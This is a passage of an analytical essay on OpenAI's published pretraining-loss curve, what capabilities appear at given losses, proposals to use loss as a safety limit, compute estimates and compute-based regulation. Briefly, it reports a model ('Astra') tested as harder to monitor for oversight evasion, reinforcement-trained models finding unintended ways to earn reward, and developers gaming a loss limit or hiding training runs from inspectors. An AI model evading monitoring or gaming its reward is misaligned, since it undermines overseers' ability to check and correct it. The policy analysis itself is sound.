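| 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.51 | forecast: further transformative abilities |

A rise in probability from 0.40 to 0.47 per token compounds over a long text, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For 200 tokens of code, a loss lower by 0.15 per token makes the real text e^(200 × 0.15), or about 10^13, times as probable.

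In October, OpenAI published 372 results on open problems in mathematics, which give an idea of the abilities behind the entry at 0.76. Of these results, 63 percent are full solutions and another 27 percent solve special cases, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*. The results cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. For 42 percent of them, OpenAI included a complete computer-checked proof. It withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

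Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If the model had a trillion active parameters, which is only a guess, 20 million tokens would take 4 × 10^19 operations, one 25-millionth of a 10^27 run. Using such an ability therefore takes very little computation compared with training a model that has it.

OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems to get these results and succeeded on 9 percent of them. On the problems in an earlier announcement, the success rate was 45 percent. Even someone who knew the loss and the finished model could have given very different forecasts, depending on which open problems they had in mind.

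### Why the curve steepened in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, plotted by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model, whose loss is even lower.

The slow line averages over two different periods. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the loss fell by about 0.08, which would have taken more than three and a half years at the line's rate of 0.022 a year. Apart from GPT-4.5, the loss then barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz dates the new improvement from GPT-5.3. So OpenAI's base models have improved quickly before, and the recent acceleration looks especially sharp because it followed almost three years with little change.

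Larger runs are one possible cause. We can estimate their effect from the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which were about 0.91 and 0.876, but the estimate depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 took to train.

| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | Fall in loss per tenfold increase in compute | Implied loss at 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.070 | 0.79 |
| 2.1 × 10^26 | 0.034 | 0.85 |

In the first case, a run of 10^27 operations should reach a loss below 0.8 without any special improvement in methods. In the second, the loss would stay well above 0.8, and better methods would have to account for the rest of the drop. Both figures assume that the loss falls by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, which overstates the drop when the loss is near its floor. They also attribute to compute any gains from better methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Identifying the cause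 of the acceleration would require operation counts that OpenAI hasn't published.

Better pretraining methods are the second candidate. Nesov thinks that new ones became available in 2026 and together give a multiplier of about 3, and sees signs of them in the loss of Claude Opus 5.5. Nesov also suspects that both companies now continue training an existing model on more text instead of starting each new model from scratch. In that case, neighbouring points on the chart may come from different stages of one long run, with the later points including all the compute of the earlier ones.

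Better data could also lower this loss more than it raises general ability. Raschka expects some future gains to come from choices such as how much code to include in the training mix. A model trained on more code will get better at predicting OpenAI's code but may improve much less at medicine or law. The chart would not show the difference.

Some of the change might not be real. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses don't correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one. A model with a loss of 0.91 with the old tokenizer would have a loss of 0.96 with the new one, even if it predicted the file equally well. An uncorrected switch would have hidden some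 of the progress after GPT-4, making the curve look too flat until 2025. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Random error seems an unlikely cause of a fall as large as 0.1, because every model was tested on the same text, and unusually easy text would have lowered all their losses. It would be a more serious problem if the test set happened to resemble newer training data. OpenAI could test for this by publishing the same models' losses on other kinds of text, such as new scientific papers or fiction.

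### Which abilities at which loss?

According to Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the chart by writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on its vertical axis. His side made the same complaint about GPT-3, and there are now six more years of evidence.

For the abilities in the table, Yudkowsky appears to be right. Pachocki connected GPT-4's loss with step-by-step reasoning, and a loss of 0.76 with new mathematics, after both abilities had appeared. The connection with reasoning is also loose, because GPT-4 reached a loss of about 0.91 in 2023, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model the following year, with almost the same loss and far more reinforcement learning. Reaching a given loss seems to make some abilities possible, and later training determines which of them users get.

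Pachocki's forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is more useful than the other entries because he made it in advance. But he predicts only that "further transformative capabilities" should appear in that range, without naming particular capabilities as Yudkowsky asked. The forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because OpenAI could count progress in biology, in running a company or in AI research as a success.

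The forecast may also come true for reasons unrelated to loss. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, it would drop from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.68 in about six. The best reasoning models have been gaining 14 ECI points a year, so they would improve by 5 to 7 points in that time even if all of the gain came from reinforcement learning. At the older rate of 0.022 a year, the same drop would take three to four years, and much else would change in that time. Pachocki says that another avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news, but he doesn't give a date for the forecast range.

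To properly test whether loss predicts ability, a forecaster would name several tasks that no model can do now and give the probability that a model can do each one by the time its loss reaches 0.69, with a stated amount of later training. The forecaster would also name some tasks that models should still fail at that point. If these predictions were no more accurate than simply extending each task's own trend over time, knowing the loss would have added nothing.

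### Loss as a limit, and Anthropic's reply

Pachocki published the series partly to propose a new safety measure. Developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Monitoring was a recent concern for OpenAI, which acknowledged when it released Astra that the model was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Fried reports that OpenAI called the decline serious.

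The proposal doesn't give the limit or the milestone, as Abu-Fadel points out, and it isn't clear who would check whether companies complied. But loss has an advantage over a count of operations, because it falls when a developer finds a better pretraining method, even if the run is no larger. For this reason, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considered loss a better basis than compute alone.

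Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. So before a large run, a developer can estimate whether the base model would cross a limit, much as OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from far smaller models.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes three reasons Kaplan gave for why loss alone would make a poor limit. The main one is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's o3 and three successive Claude Sonnet models had already shown.

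Developers could also change the figure by changing how they train the model or format the evaluation. For example, a company could stay above a limit by leaving code that resembles the test set out of its training data. The base model would then predict the test set badly, but the company could teach it to program in a later stage that the limit doesn't cover. Also, nobody can directly compare one company's losses with another's, only the slopes of their loss curves.

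The last reason is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, because it would keep them from improving their base models. That could be more dangerous, since a model trained with reinforcement learning may find ways to get the reward that its developers did not intend.

Anthropic instead proposes tracking several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It says it will share data with OpenAI and other developers and keep working with outside evaluators. oaoage adds that Anthropic calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial. Using several measures makes gaming harder than using one, but it also makes writing a rule harder because somebody has to decide what happens when the measures conflict.

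### Why outside estimates were too high

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov's estimate for Opus 4 and its successors shows how this can happen. Nesov estimated the cost of producing a token from the price of the model's answers and an assumed profit margin. Nesov then used that cost and an assumption about how efficiently the chips work to estimate the number of active parameters, and assumed a number of training tokens per parameter to get the training compute.

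After the disclosure, Nesov revised several of these assumptions at once. The bottom row of the table applies the 6ND rule to each set.

| Assumption | Earlier | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chips' capacity in use when answering | 0.6 to 0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
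| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Operations | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The total falls by a factor of four, although no single change is larger than a factor of two. An error in the model's size is squared in the total, because the number of tokens is a multiple of the number of parameters. Reducing the model from 650 to 450 billion parameters therefore roughly halves the operations, and the lower ratio of tokens to parameters halves them again.

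The revised figures are still guesses, chosen to fit a statement that gives only an upper limit. Nesov now expects Anthropic's next large model to be trained with about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 16-bit arithmetic; the earlier guess was 6 × 10^27 in 8-bit. Anthropic has postponed the model's pretraining until January 2027.

The estimate for Astra could be too high in the same way, but OpenAI disclosed the number of chips, which makes an error that large less likely. If the true figure were a quarter of 10^27, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would have needed only 29 days.

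### Rules that count operations

A model trained with 7.3 × 10^25 operations is above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk but below California's threshold for a frontier model. California's law would still apply to Anthropic if it has also trained a larger model. But a company that has trained nothing larger could have a model near the frontier that California's definition does not cover.

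This problem is harder for international agreements, because inspectors have to find runs that somebody wants to hide. By the same arithmetic as for Astra, 10,000 Blackwell chips could complete 7.3 × 10^25 operations in 84 days. An inspector looking for clusters of 100,000 chips would miss a site a tenth as large, and such sites are becoming more common. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

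backslashN sees bad news here for a proposal known as Plan A. It would make improvements in training algorithms public, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. That theory fails if better algorithms bring dangerous abilities within reach of clusters that nobody watches. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, drew the conclusion that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had assumed, so a pause in development could not last as long.

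Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, which may be more than the models under 10^26 had. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the new pretraining methods have a multiplier of 3. Someone with those methods would still need 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2, so a limit of 10^26 would be just low enough. After another threefold improvement, the same abilities would take 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and the limit would have to fall by the same factor.

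An agreement could limit loss instead, but inspectors would find that harder to enforce. They can count chips and measure electricity without seeing the model. To measure loss, they need the base model, a test that the developer has never seen, and some assurance that the developer has not kept a better model elsewhere.
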